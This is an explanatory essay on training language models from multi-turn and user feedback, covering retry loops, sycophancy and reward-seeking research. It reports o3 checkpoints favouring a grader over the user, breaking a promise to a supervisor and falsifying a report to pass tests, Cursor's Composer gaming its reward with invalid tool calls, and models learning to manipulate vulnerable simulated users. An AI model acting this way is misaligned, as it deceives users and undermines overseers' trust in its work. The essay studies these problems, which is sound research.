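A person who rejects a model's solution to a maths problem may be mistaken, but the retry loop gives the model no practice at handling mistaken rejections. A right answer ends the rollout, so if the answer key is reliable, "try again" follows only wrong answers, and changing the answer is always sensible during training. Mu and colleagues explicitly assume a user whose feedback is consistent and rigorous, and they use a fixed message. Klissarov and colleagues note that in RL²F, where the feedback consists of hints, the model can tell from the presence of a hint alone that its last answer earned no reward.

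### What a complaint is worth in use

Suppose a model's first answers are right 80% of the time, and users challenge 70% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. These invented rates show how much the retry loop can differ from actual use. The table covers 1,000 conversations with at most one challenge each. The last row assumes that the model always changes its answer when challenged, and that half of the challenged wrong answers become right.

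| | Retry loop | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers challenged | 200 of 200 | 140 of 200 |
| Right answers challenged | 0 of 800 | 80 of 800 |
| Share of challenged answers that are wrong | 100% | 64% |
| Final accuracy | 90% | 79% |

When users challenge its answers, the model abandons a right answer 36% of the time. Overall, it gains 70 right answers and loses 80, so it would have done slightly better by ignoring the challenges. In the retry loop, the same behaviour raises accuracy by 10 points.

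If p is first-answer accuracy, d the share of wrong answers that users challenge and m the share of right ones, then

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{challenged}) = \frac{(1-p)\,d}{(1-p)\,d + p\,m}$$

In the retry loop m is zero, so the result is 1, meaning that every challenged answer is wrong, whatever the model's accuracy. In use, a challenge becomes weaker evidence of an error as the model improves. At 95% accuracy and the same rates of challenge, only 27% of challenged answers would be wrong. Above 87.5% accuracy, most challenges are mistaken.

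An answer that is probably wrong can still be the best one available. Say the model has answered 3 to the remainder problem, and a challenge leaves that answer with a 36% chance of being right. If the model can't tell the other six remainders apart, each has about an 11% chance. The model should check its working and keep the 3 if it finds no mistake, but the retry loop never rewards keeping a challenged answer.

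UFO's repetition penalty adds to the pressure, since a model that stands by its answer after a complaint loses reward. The blank-message experiment suggests that a model can learn to treat any second turn as a sign of error. Such a model might revise a correct solution even when the user only asks for an explanation of one step.

The original argument for multi-turn training therefore applies to the retry loop too. The loop trains the model on some later turns, but never on one where the user objects to a correct answer, so the model's behaviour there depends on how its training generalises. It might generalise well, because a model that rechecks its working after each complaint would often confirm a right answer, but the loop never rewards it for confirming one.

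### Right answers abandoned under doubt

K-turn accuracy, the main measure in the retry experiments, stops at the first correct answer, so it can't show whether the model would keep that answer when challenged. A model that would abandon every correct answer when challenged could still get a perfect score.

Kumar and colleagues' figures from 2024 are more informative, because they prompted the model after right answers as well as wrong ones. Before training in self-correction, their model abandoned 30% of its right answers and corrected about 10% of its wrong ones. Their prompt only suggested a possible error, so a user who flatly calls an answer wrong applies more pressure. But newer models may be less likely to abandon right answers.

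The same experiments suggest that single-turn training has a benefit, even though it makes a model tend to repeat its answers. Kumar and colleagues' single-turn version lost only 2.4 points between its first and second answers, compared with 11.2 for the untrained model. These are net figures, so they don't show how many right answers it abandoned. But a model that tends to repeat itself is less likely to abandon a right answer when challenged, just as it is less likely to correct a wrong one. Retry training weakens this tendency, so it may also remove some of the protection against mistaken challenges. To find out, researchers would have to challenge answers from both kinds of model and report the results for right and wrong answers separately.

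Klissarov and colleagues ask in their conclusion whether the mechanism that makes a model more adaptable could also encourage sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. They leave the question open and call for further safety research.

A conversation printed by Klissarov and colleagues shows why a model's readiness to change its mind is weak evidence of what it has learned. A teacher told the original Gemini 2.5 Flash that its mistake was probably assuming that a function was small. The model considered the objection, found no error in its assumption and kept its answer. Klissarov and colleagues describe this as a possible lack of "in-context plasticity", the ability to change a prediction in response to new information. The RL²F model used a similar hint as the starting point for its next attempt. That response was better because the teacher had the solution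 and was right, but the original model's response would have been better if a confused student had raised the same objection to a correct solution. Klissarov and colleagues also cite a theoretical account of learning from language feedback that lists unbiased feedback among the conditions for effective learning. Their teacher nearly meets that condition, but many users won't.

### Practice with mistaken challenges

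The obvious remedy is to put some mistaken feedback into training, but the developer has to separate the feedback from the reward, because in the standard loop both come from the same check. If a faulty verifier rejects a right answer, the model gets mistaken feedback and no reward for that answer. It then earns reward by finding something the verifier will accept. Experiments on noisy verifiers show that training can work despite such errors, but this training doesn't teach a model to resist mistaken feedback.

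Teaching a model to resist wrong feedback requires messages that are sometimes wrong and a reward that stays accurate. On the remainder problem, the model might correctly answer 3 and be told that this is incorrect. The rollout earns 1 if its final answer is still 3 and 0 if it has switched to 5. A group of such rollouts will usually contain both outcomes, which gives GRPO a difference in reward to train on.

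The ratio d/m determines how much trust in complaints this training rewards. In the invented example, the ratio is seven, meaning a wrong answer is seven times as likely to draw a challenge as a right one. In the retry loop, it is infinite, because right answers are never challenged. In Kumar and colleagues' SCoRe, it is 1, because every first answer gets the same prompt. That prompt contains no information about whether the answer is right, so the model has to judge from its own working.

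SCoRe is therefore a limiting case of training on mixed feedback, and its results are encouraging. The trained model abandoned about 2% of its right answers, down from 30%, and the share of wrong answers it corrected rose from about 10% to 14.5%. But SCoRe's first training stage and its bonus for improvement also contributed, so the mixture of right and wrong first answers doesn't explain all of the improvement. And because the model was never told in the prompt that a right answer was wrong, the experiment is weaker evidence about how it would respond to a user who insists that one is.

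A ratio of 1 would also be a poor imitation of most users, whose complaints carry information. A model trained only at that ratio could learn to disregard complaints. A developer who wants training to resemble use would need an intermediate ratio, ideally estimated from real conversations. This would take more computation than the ordinary loop, but not prohibitively more. In the example, 200 of every 1,000 rollouts need a second turn, and 280 would if the training program also challenged 10% of the right answers.

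When feedback gives a reason, the model has a better chance of telling whether the feedback is right. Suppose the model correctly answers that the remainder is 3, and the user objects that 7 × 28 is 192, so the remainder must be 0. The model can work out that 7 × 28 is 196 and explain the mistake. If the user had written only "wrong", the model would have no reasoning to check. In an RL²F-style set-up, a developer could have the teacher make plausible but false objections to some of the right answers. The student would then have to assess each hint rather than simply follow it, as it can when the teacher is always right.

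### When the grader and the user want different things

Training on mistaken messages still relies on a reward that is always right, at least by the standard of the program that computes it. A model trained on such a reward might learn to give users what they want, or to find out what the grader accepts and produce that. The two strategies earn the same reward whenever the grader accepts exactly what the user wants.

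In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI (2026) call the second strategy reward-seeking. They define it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adapts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. Their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, includes an example from late in the training of OpenAI's o3. A user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of metadata showed a grader that rewarded even ones. The model returned 4 to satisfy the grader.

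Such examples are easy to collect but hard to turn into a measurement. A model can act on its beliefs about a grader without mentioning them in its reasoning. If researchers state the grader's preference in the prompt, a capable model may suspect it is being tested. One model chose the user's preference because it thought the graders would reward that.

Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs through fine-tuning. They generated thousands of fictional articles, memos, transcripts and textbooks in which the grader preferred one coding style and another authority preferred the opposite. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The documents described only what each authority wanted, never how AI models behaved, so the models had no behaviour to imitate. For a feature such as double quotation marks,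 r₁ is the share of programs that have it when the grader in the documents wants it and the other authority doesn't, and r₂ is the share when those preferences are reversed. The researchers measured the difference r₁ − r₂, which is positive when the model's programs favour the grader's preferred style. For the main results, they converted the rates to log-odds so that changes in very common or very rare features could still register.

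The second authority was essential because, when the researchers described only one authority's preference in early trials, the models inferred that the others shared it. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that EU law favoured a certain style and inferred that the leadership must favour it too. Giving the two authorities conflicting preferences rules out the possibility that a model follows one because it infers that the other agrees.

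To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority each time. On the other three sets of tasks, it failed for the version trained to please users, which appeared to favour the grader slightly. The researchers attribute this to weak training and the original model's existing tendency to favour graders. That is plausible, but the method was still least reliable on the comparison that matters most here, between graders and users.

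### What changed during o3's training

The main experiment covered four checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of o3. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. For each checkpoint, the researchers made 36 fine-tuned copies, covering three coding styles, six pairs of authorities and both directions of preference. They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

On average, the gap in favour of the grader grew from the early to the late checkpoints, whether the opposing authority was the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. The gaps between pairs without the grader changed comparatively little, so the model did not simply become more responsive to authorities in general. The increase was clear on short programming tasks, but smaller and mixed on two of the other three sets used to check the method.

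The choice of quotation marks is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, which it then needed to complete its task. In one condition, the documents described a grader that rewarded completing tasks and leaders who demanded honesty. In the other, they described the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

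| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion (%) | Grader rewards honesty (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Late | 87 | 9 | 78 |

In one conversation from the late checkpoint, the model recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a serious failure. It then reasoned that an honest refusal would fail the grader's unit tests, so it made the promise and broke it. The pattern was similar in a second test, where the model could falsify a regulatory report.

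The late checkpoint's 87% was close to its rate before any fine-tuning on documents, so the documents about a grader that rewards completion hardly changed its behaviour. But the documents about one that rewards honesty made it keep its promise nine times in ten. Its honesty therefore depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded.

These results come from one training run, and the tested checkpoints lacked the safety training a developer would normally add. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. They considered whether later checkpoints might just absorb the documents better or have more room to recall them in longer reasoning, and found neither explained the results. They couldn't rule out that some unnoticed difference between the documents favoured the grader.

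The first outside replication, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), found no such effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after its training with verifiable rewards. This was a course project on a very different model, so it doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it does count against the idea that such training always produces reward-seeking.

Training that rewards cheating seems to have a stronger effect. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to exploit their graders. In gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in favour of the grader on one coding style rose from 33 to 86 points. In Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15, consistent with Redwood's impression that this model had taken up cheating less thoroughly. If the hackable test suites that the Qwen Team had to monitor also teach a model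 to look for whatever the grader accepts, they could do more harm than a few learned shortcuts would.

### More environments and a more general strategy

Developers have good reason to add more kinds of feedback environment, because practice with hints on maths carried over to some other tasks and a wider range of training might improve that transfer. But variety also changes which strategies are worth learning for the model.

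Suppose a developer has compute for 10,000 rollouts. If they all run in one environment, a trick that works only there and a general habit of working out what the grader rewards can both help in all 10,000. If the developer splits the rollouts evenly across 100 environments, each trick can help in only 100 rollouts, while the habit can still help in all 10,000. Training then reinforces the habit far more often than any single trick.

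*Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to explore the hypothesis that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the model, reward-seeking can dominate after training even if it was very rare at the start, as long as training is diverse enough. When diversity and the initial probability of reward-seeking are plotted on logarithmic scales, the boundary of the region where reward-seeking dominates is roughly a straight line, so multiplying diversity by a roughly constant factor can offset each tenfold drop in the initial probability.

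*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and the researchers tested it on several reinforcement learning set-ups. The framework predicts that, at a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

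Variety should favour checking one's work and paying attention to what the user asked for as well as reward-seeking, because they are also useful almost everywhere. Which strategy wins depends on how common each is at the start and how much reward each earns. Reward-seeking has an advantage whenever the grader departs from what the user wants, because only the reward-seeker gets full marks in those cases.

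For the same reason, adding environments may not remove reward-seeking once a model has learned it. The usual way to stop a model relying on a misleading cue is to train it on cases where following the cue leads to failure. Højmark and colleagues point out that this may not work on a competent reward-seeker, because it predicts what the grader will reward in the new cases too and scores as highly as a model with the intended goal. Training might then change only its predictions about what is rewarded.

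If some environments included mistaken challenges to right answers, a model could no longer do well everywhere by always giving way to complaints. This would do less to stop the model from serving the grader, since it could learn to stand by its right answers because it predicts that they will match the hidden answer key. Serving the grader makes little difference in school arithmetic, where the answer in the key is the one the user wants. It matters more for code, where the tests cover only part of what the user wants.

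The o3 experiment wasn't designed to test whether retry training itself increases reward-seeking. There is some reason to suspect it does, because the retry loop shows the model the grader's verdict mid-rollout and rewards the model for adapting. A developer could test this by training two copies of a model on the same problems, one with retries and one without, and applying the grader-against-user comparison to both. With three coding styles and two directions of preference, that would take six fine-tuned copies of each model.

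## What changes when the feedback comes from real users?

Training on people's real conversations with a model seems the obvious way to make training resemble use. The developer doesn't need to imitate a user, because the complaints, corrections and changes of mind come from the people who made the requests, and in their natural proportions.

### The case for training on deployment

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, argues that for training to work well, a task must be "grindable" as well as verifiable, meaning that many copies of the model can attempt it from the same starting point. A thousand agents can each get a copy of a software project, but a real online shop would block them if they all tried its checkout, and nobody can rerun an election or a court case. For such work, he says, the most useful information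 appears only in deployment, where a model meets real organisations and makes its typical mistakes. Patel estimates that 30–50% of a lab's compute goes to serving users, and he calls it a waste that this does so little to improve the model.

A second argument is that users know what they want, and a verifier can only approximate that. *The Verification Horizon* calls users the most faithful verifiers for this reason. The Qwen Team prefers to train on user feedback directly and argues against training a reward model on users' judgments. A fixed reward model simplifies what people want, the team argues, and a stronger model will learn to exploit the difference.

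The main technical difficulty, which Patel also raises, is that GRPO compares several attempts at the same question, but a person reads one answer and replies once. A developer can't go back and see how that person would have reacted to 15 other answers. Patel notes that weight updates need a lot of data, so the products that have learned online so far have had to learn the same thing across millions of users. To learn from an individual conversation, a method has to extract a signal from one attempt and one reply.

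### From a reply to a training signal

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) compares the probability a model assigns to its own answer before and after it is given the user's reply. In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only "yes" or "no". The model answers "YES, water is wet," and the user complains that they had asked for only yes or no.

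The training program then builds a second prompt, which contains the original question and the complaint, labelled as a future message that should guide the answer. It doesn't generate a new answer. It runs the old one through the model under both prompts and records the probability of each token. If pᵢ is the probability of the answer's i-th token under the first prompt and p′ᵢ its probability under the second, the token's advantage is

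$$A_i = \log \frac{p'_i}{p_i}$$

Suppose the comma after "YES" had a probability of 0.6 under the first prompt and 0.06 under the second. Its advantage is log 0.1, or about −2.3, so the update makes the comma less likely. "YES" fits the complaint, so its probability stays the same or rises. If the user had changed the subject instead, the probabilities under the two prompts would be nearly the same, and the model would learn almost nothing.

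Kleine Buening and colleagues call the method Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). It resembles SERL but needs no separate reward, because the model's reaction to the reply determines whether each token becomes more or less likely. The researchers prove that, under idealised assumptions about users and the model, SDPO maximises the user's unstated reward.

One of those assumptions is that the model treats the user's reply as an instruction. A model that merely predicted text might instead treat "I said YES or NO only" as evidence that the user had just seen a wordy answer, and so make the wordy answer more likely. SDPO also has no check on whether the user is right. If a user wrongly rejects the answer 3 to the remainder problem, a model that tends to defer to users will become less likely to answer 3 in future conversations too. The same message has much less effect on a model that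 would have kept its answer.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained models on about 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a selection from WildChat that favours messages expressing dissatisfaction or asking for a correction. These conversations yielded about 50,000 replies. The researchers also trained one model on a random WildChat sample of the same size.

| Model and training data | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Arena-Hard, maths and coding | Arena-Hard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
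|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 37.9 | 81.9 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, selected | 46.1 | 83.2 | 7.8 | 7.9 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, selected | 51.9 | 85.0 | 15.5 | 16.2 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, random | 50.7 | 84.5 | 13.4 | 14.0 | 62.4 |

AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's chat answers, and IFEval measures whether the model follows explicit instructions, such as those on format. Scores on both improved every time. Maths and coding scores improved once and fell twice, and scores on MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge and reasoning, changed by less than a point. The models therefore mainly learned from users' replies to answer in the way people had asked.

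The gains did not come from copying the logged answers. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B directly on those answers lowered its AlpacaEval score to 18.9. However, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the answers, so the Qwen models were learning from users' reactions to other models' mistakes. Conditions will match as promised only if a developer trains on conversations with the current version of the model, which most research on user logs can't do.

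### How much do the users' words add?

In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested two other ways to use the same kind of data. They first had GPT-4o sort the user messages in WildChat. About 27% were opening requests, 40% were new requests, and 27% asked for another attempt with some feedback. Only 1.3% expressed satisfaction.

Their first method uses the messages that contain feedback. The model rewrites its unsatisfactory answer using the user's reply, and preference tuning then trains it to favour the rewrite over the original. Their second method also works for requests without feedback. A language model summarises the user's past conversations in a short description, or persona. The model being trained writes 64 answers to a request, and a reward model given the persona picks the best and worst for preference tuning.

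Each method had a control that left out the user. In the table, UserEval is the share of comparisons in which a judge, told to choose as that user would, preferred the model's reply to ChatGPT's original reply.

| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | UserEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 20.9 | 21.3 |
| Rewrites without the user's reply | 46.3 | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| Rewrites with the user's reply | 52.0 | 35.2 | 51.2 |
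| Reward model without a persona | 47.9 | 77.0 | 64.4 |
| Reward model with a persona | 51.3 | 77.9 | 64.3 |

Most of the improvement did not depend on the users' replies, which added 5.7 of the 19.5 points that the rewrites gained on UserEval and about a point or less on the two standard tests. The first method also relied heavily on the reward model to discard rewrites that were worse than the originals. Jin and colleagues report a gain of 23.4 points on the user-based test with this and other filtering, but only 2.5 without it.

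The data may understate what feedback can do. The researchers didn't want to train on ChatGPT's output, so they kept the users' messages and had Llama write new replies to them. A complaint in this dataset therefore follows an answer that the user never saw.

Jin and colleagues also report that similar feedback raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%, but this feedback came from simulated users. The researchers took 10,000 faulty maths solutions whose steps human annotators had marked as right or wrong, and the simulated users made comments such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error." The result supports worded feedback that locates a mistake, but a real user who needs help with a problem often can't say which step is wrong. The test also lacked the control used in the other tests, in which the model rewrites its solution without the comment.

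The best evidence that real users can improve a model's ability to solve problems comes from *The Verification Horizon*. The users were senior software engineers at the company, who used a coding assistant every day and could read and run its code. The dataset contains 125,528 sessions. A language model labelled each message after the first by what it implied about the assistant's previous work. It labelled 76.6% neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive.

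The Qwen Team's method, Span-KTO, applies each label to the whole stretch of work before the message. If x is the context and yₜ the t-th token that the assistant wrote, it computes for a stretch S

$$r(S) = \sum_{t \in S} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

which measures how much more likely the work has become since training began. The update pushes this figure above a running average for work that the engineers approved of, and below it for work that they rejected. On neutral stretches, the model simply learns to imitate the assistant.

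The model trained with Span-KTO solved 59.8% of issues on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% for a model that imitated all the same sessions and ignored the labels. On Aone-bench, the company's private software engineering benchmark, the scores were 28.1% and 14.8%. Nobody outside the company can check the Aone-bench result, and that benchmark may resemble the engineers' daily work more than public ones do. The comparison also omits the model's scores before training. Plain imitation may have lowered them, as it did for Kleine Buening and colleagues' Qwen3-4B. If so, part of Span-KTO's advantage comes from avoiding that harm rather than from improving the original model.

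A simpler use of the labels was unreliable. When the team removed the rejected stretches from the imitation data, the average score on three versions of SWE-bench fell from 41.8% to 37.2%. Giving those stretches 80% of the normal weight raised it to 44.4%, but giving them 50% lowered it to 35.1%. A rejected stretch can contain dozens of sensible commands and one mistake, so discarding it loses a lot of good work.

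### Requests that should not become habits

A reasonable follow-up request doesn't necessarily mean the first answer was bad. A user who gets a correct chart and then asks for blue bars has not found a mistake. If training teaches the model to draw blue bars from the start, it may annoy the next user.

This may explain the results of Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. They took conversations from WildChat and LMSYS, a collection from a site where people compare models, and selected answers that had drawn negative feedback. GPT-4o-mini wrote two sets of new answers, one using only the users' requests and the other also using their feedback. They then fine-tuned two older 7-billion-parameter models separately on each set. MT-Bench has 80 fairly short questions written by researchers. WildBench has longer and more complex requests from real users.

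| Logs and model | MT-Bench, request alone | MT-Bench, with feedback | WildBench, request alone | WildBench, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, Vicuna | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.65 | 24.47 |
| LMSYS, Mistral | 5.87 | 5.86 | 48.97 | 41.47 |
| WildChat, Vicuna | 6.38 | 6.86 | 27.97 | 23.38 |
| WildChat, Mistral | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.66 | 31.80 |

The feedback helped in three of the four comparisons on short questions and hurt in all four on longer ones. Liu, Zhang and Choi suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes follows the requests less closely. They also consider the simpler explanation that WildBench tasks are harder. Even so, a reward model given only the original request preferred the new answer written with feedback to the one written without it only 19% of the time. When it was also given the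 feedback, it had almost no preference.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, try to separate lasting lessons from one-off wishes. Their method, SLIFT, has the model split each reply into parts and compare every part with the original request. Let V(x) be the set of fully valid answers to request x, and V(x; c) the valid answers that also satisfy part c of the reply. The part is a "Fix" if

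$$V(x; c) = V(x)$$

because every valid answer had to satisfy it anyway. It is a "Spec" if only some valid answers satisfy it, and "Null" if it gives no reliable guidance on the original request. On the remainder problem, "the answer should be 3" is a Fix, "use modular arithmetic" is a Spec, and "now write me a poem" is Null.

Two small sets of added weights then learn from different parts of the feedback. The Generalist learns from Fixes, using a version of SDPO, and changes the model's default answer. The Specialist learns from Specs. It reads the request and the default answer, then either leaves the answer alone or proposes a refinement. Qwen3-8B labeled about 19% of the parts of real users' feedback as Fixes, 43% as Specs and 38% as Null. By this count, if a method turned every reply into a default, most of what it learned would be wrong.

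SLIFT raised Ministral3-14B's score by 3.8 points on IFEval and 2.5 points on AlpacaEval. MMLU-Pro fell by 0.1 points, and the Specialist proposed no changes on the test's 12,032 questions. Sending Fixes and Specs to the Generalist together gave scores about 2 points lower on IFEval and AlpacaEval, so separating them accounts for a good part of the modest gain. As with SDPO, the gain is in following instructions and not in reasoning. Sorting feedback also doesn't establish whether it is true. A false correction should count as Null, but the model can recognise it as false only if it already has the correct information.

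Li, Pan and colleagues also measured how often users give fully usable feedback, meaning feedback that is relevant and specific, identifies a problem and can be acted on. They found it in 50.4% of tasks with real users and 97.0% of tasks with simulated ones. The gap was almost as large when they compared tasks of the same kind. Results from simulated users, including SDPO's rapid adaptation to individual preferences, therefore probably overstate how fast a model would learn from people.

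### Training on a live product

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, trains on conversations with the current version of its model. It began with a simpler product called Tab, which suggests the programmer's next edit. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain a basic version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

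$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The company needed about two hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next update. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The benefit was mostly that programmers saw fewer suggestions they didn't want.

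Tab suits this kind of training because it handles more than 400 million requests a day and each one gets a quick yes or no. Composer, Cursor's coding agent, is closer to the conversations that multi-turn training tries to imitate. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, published in March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that a programmer's computer is far easier to simulate than the programmer. They therefore release a version of the model, convert users' responses into rewards, update the weights and test the new version for regressions before releasing it. Each cycle takes about five hours, which is short enough that nearly all the data comes from the version being trained. However, the signal is so noisy that each update still needs billions of tokens.

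The company measured the benefit to Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, giving some users the new version and others the old one. The new version's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses were 10.3% faster. The post gives no sample sizes or margins of error. When a programmer keeps an edit, that is decent evidence that the code is useful, but none of these measures shows whether Composer can solve harder problems than before.

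Composer also learned ways to avoid bad rewards. The company had originally discarded examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The company fixed the first problem by counting invalid calls as failures and the second by changing the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in a live product because real users notice when their work isn't getting done. However, users are more likely to notice a missing edit than a subtle bug.

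Clicks can also provide a reward. In a ten-day test on the shopping site Taobao, *AIGQ* (2026) found that updating the model daily on users' clicks increased the click-through rate of suggested searches. The reward was based on the click-through rate, so this increase shows that the training worked, but not that shoppers found better products.

### Silence and unusual users

The trick with broken tool calls worked because missing data carried no penalty. Chat logs have missing data too, because a user who gives up and closes the window leaves no reply to learn from. About 6,000 of the 20,000 conversations in WildFeedback had no follow-up, and figures from the MonitrLLM pilot imply that about a fifth of all reported failures drew no further message.

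Training programs also miss feedback that people do give. Liu, Zhang and Choi labelled every user turn in 108 conversations, and GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the feedback they had labelled, even with an improved prompt. Neutral messages are also hard to interpret, because a programmer who moves on to the next request may have been satisfied or may have fixed the code by hand.

Users who do respond may not be able to judge a difficult answer. The Qwen Team's engineers could run the code, but someone who asks for a proof or a diagnosis often depends on the model because they can't check the answer themselves. In the customer-service study, participants approved of failed conversations about as often as successful ones. The Qwen Team had its labelling model record whether each criticism was fair, separately from whether it was negative. That could filter out some mistakes, but it means a model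 again has to decide whether the user is right.

The people in these datasets are also unusual. WildChat's users got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their conversations, and many LMSYS users were there to test models. Jin and colleagues found that training on data from 1,268 users worked better than training on the same amount from ten. But a broad sample still leaves open whose preferences a model should follow. In their sample of WildChat users, 59.8% preferred expert-level answers and 24.1% preferred answers that a beginner could follow. If feedback from all of them trains one set of default habits, those habits will tend to suit the larger group.

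Personas are meant to solve this, but they require the developer to keep a profile of what each person has asked for. Liu, Zhang and Choi are also concerned that a model trained on private conversations could reproduce them for someone else. Kleine Buening and colleagues call for consent and transparency, and warn that users could deliberately steer a model towards unsafe behaviour because SDPO can't distinguish malicious replies from helpful ones.

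### Learning to please

A model can also earn approval by manipulating the user instead of doing the task well. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on approval from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify them and behaved normally with everyone else, so a measure of behavior averaged over all users would hardly have changed. Extra safety training and filtering by a model judge helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

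A milder version of this problem reached the public on April 25, 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It did not isolate the effect of the ratings, so the episode is weaker evidence about their role than a controlled experiment would be.

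OpenAI's release of a sycophantic model update is evidence about how developers measure benefit. The update did well in automatic evaluations and in an A/B test with a small group of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users seemed to like it. An A/B test that measures user approval can't detect flattery, because flattery increases approval.

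Liu, Zhang and Choi later found the problem in ordinary logs, where the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. On LMSYS, many came from people trying to get around a model's safety rules, who praised it when it complied. A developer who rewarded every expression of thanks would reward those answers too. Negative feedback is safer in this respect and much more common, but a model can still reduce complaints by agreeing with people.

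Whether a programmer keeps an edit depends at least partly on whether the code works, so it is harder to influence with charm than a thumbs-up, which depends on the first impression. After the rollback, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. But long-term feedback is slow to arrive, and Composer's five-hour training cycle is possible because users usually respond within an hour of a suggested edit. If an AI developer waits weeks to learn whether advice was good, the model that gave it will be many versions out of date.
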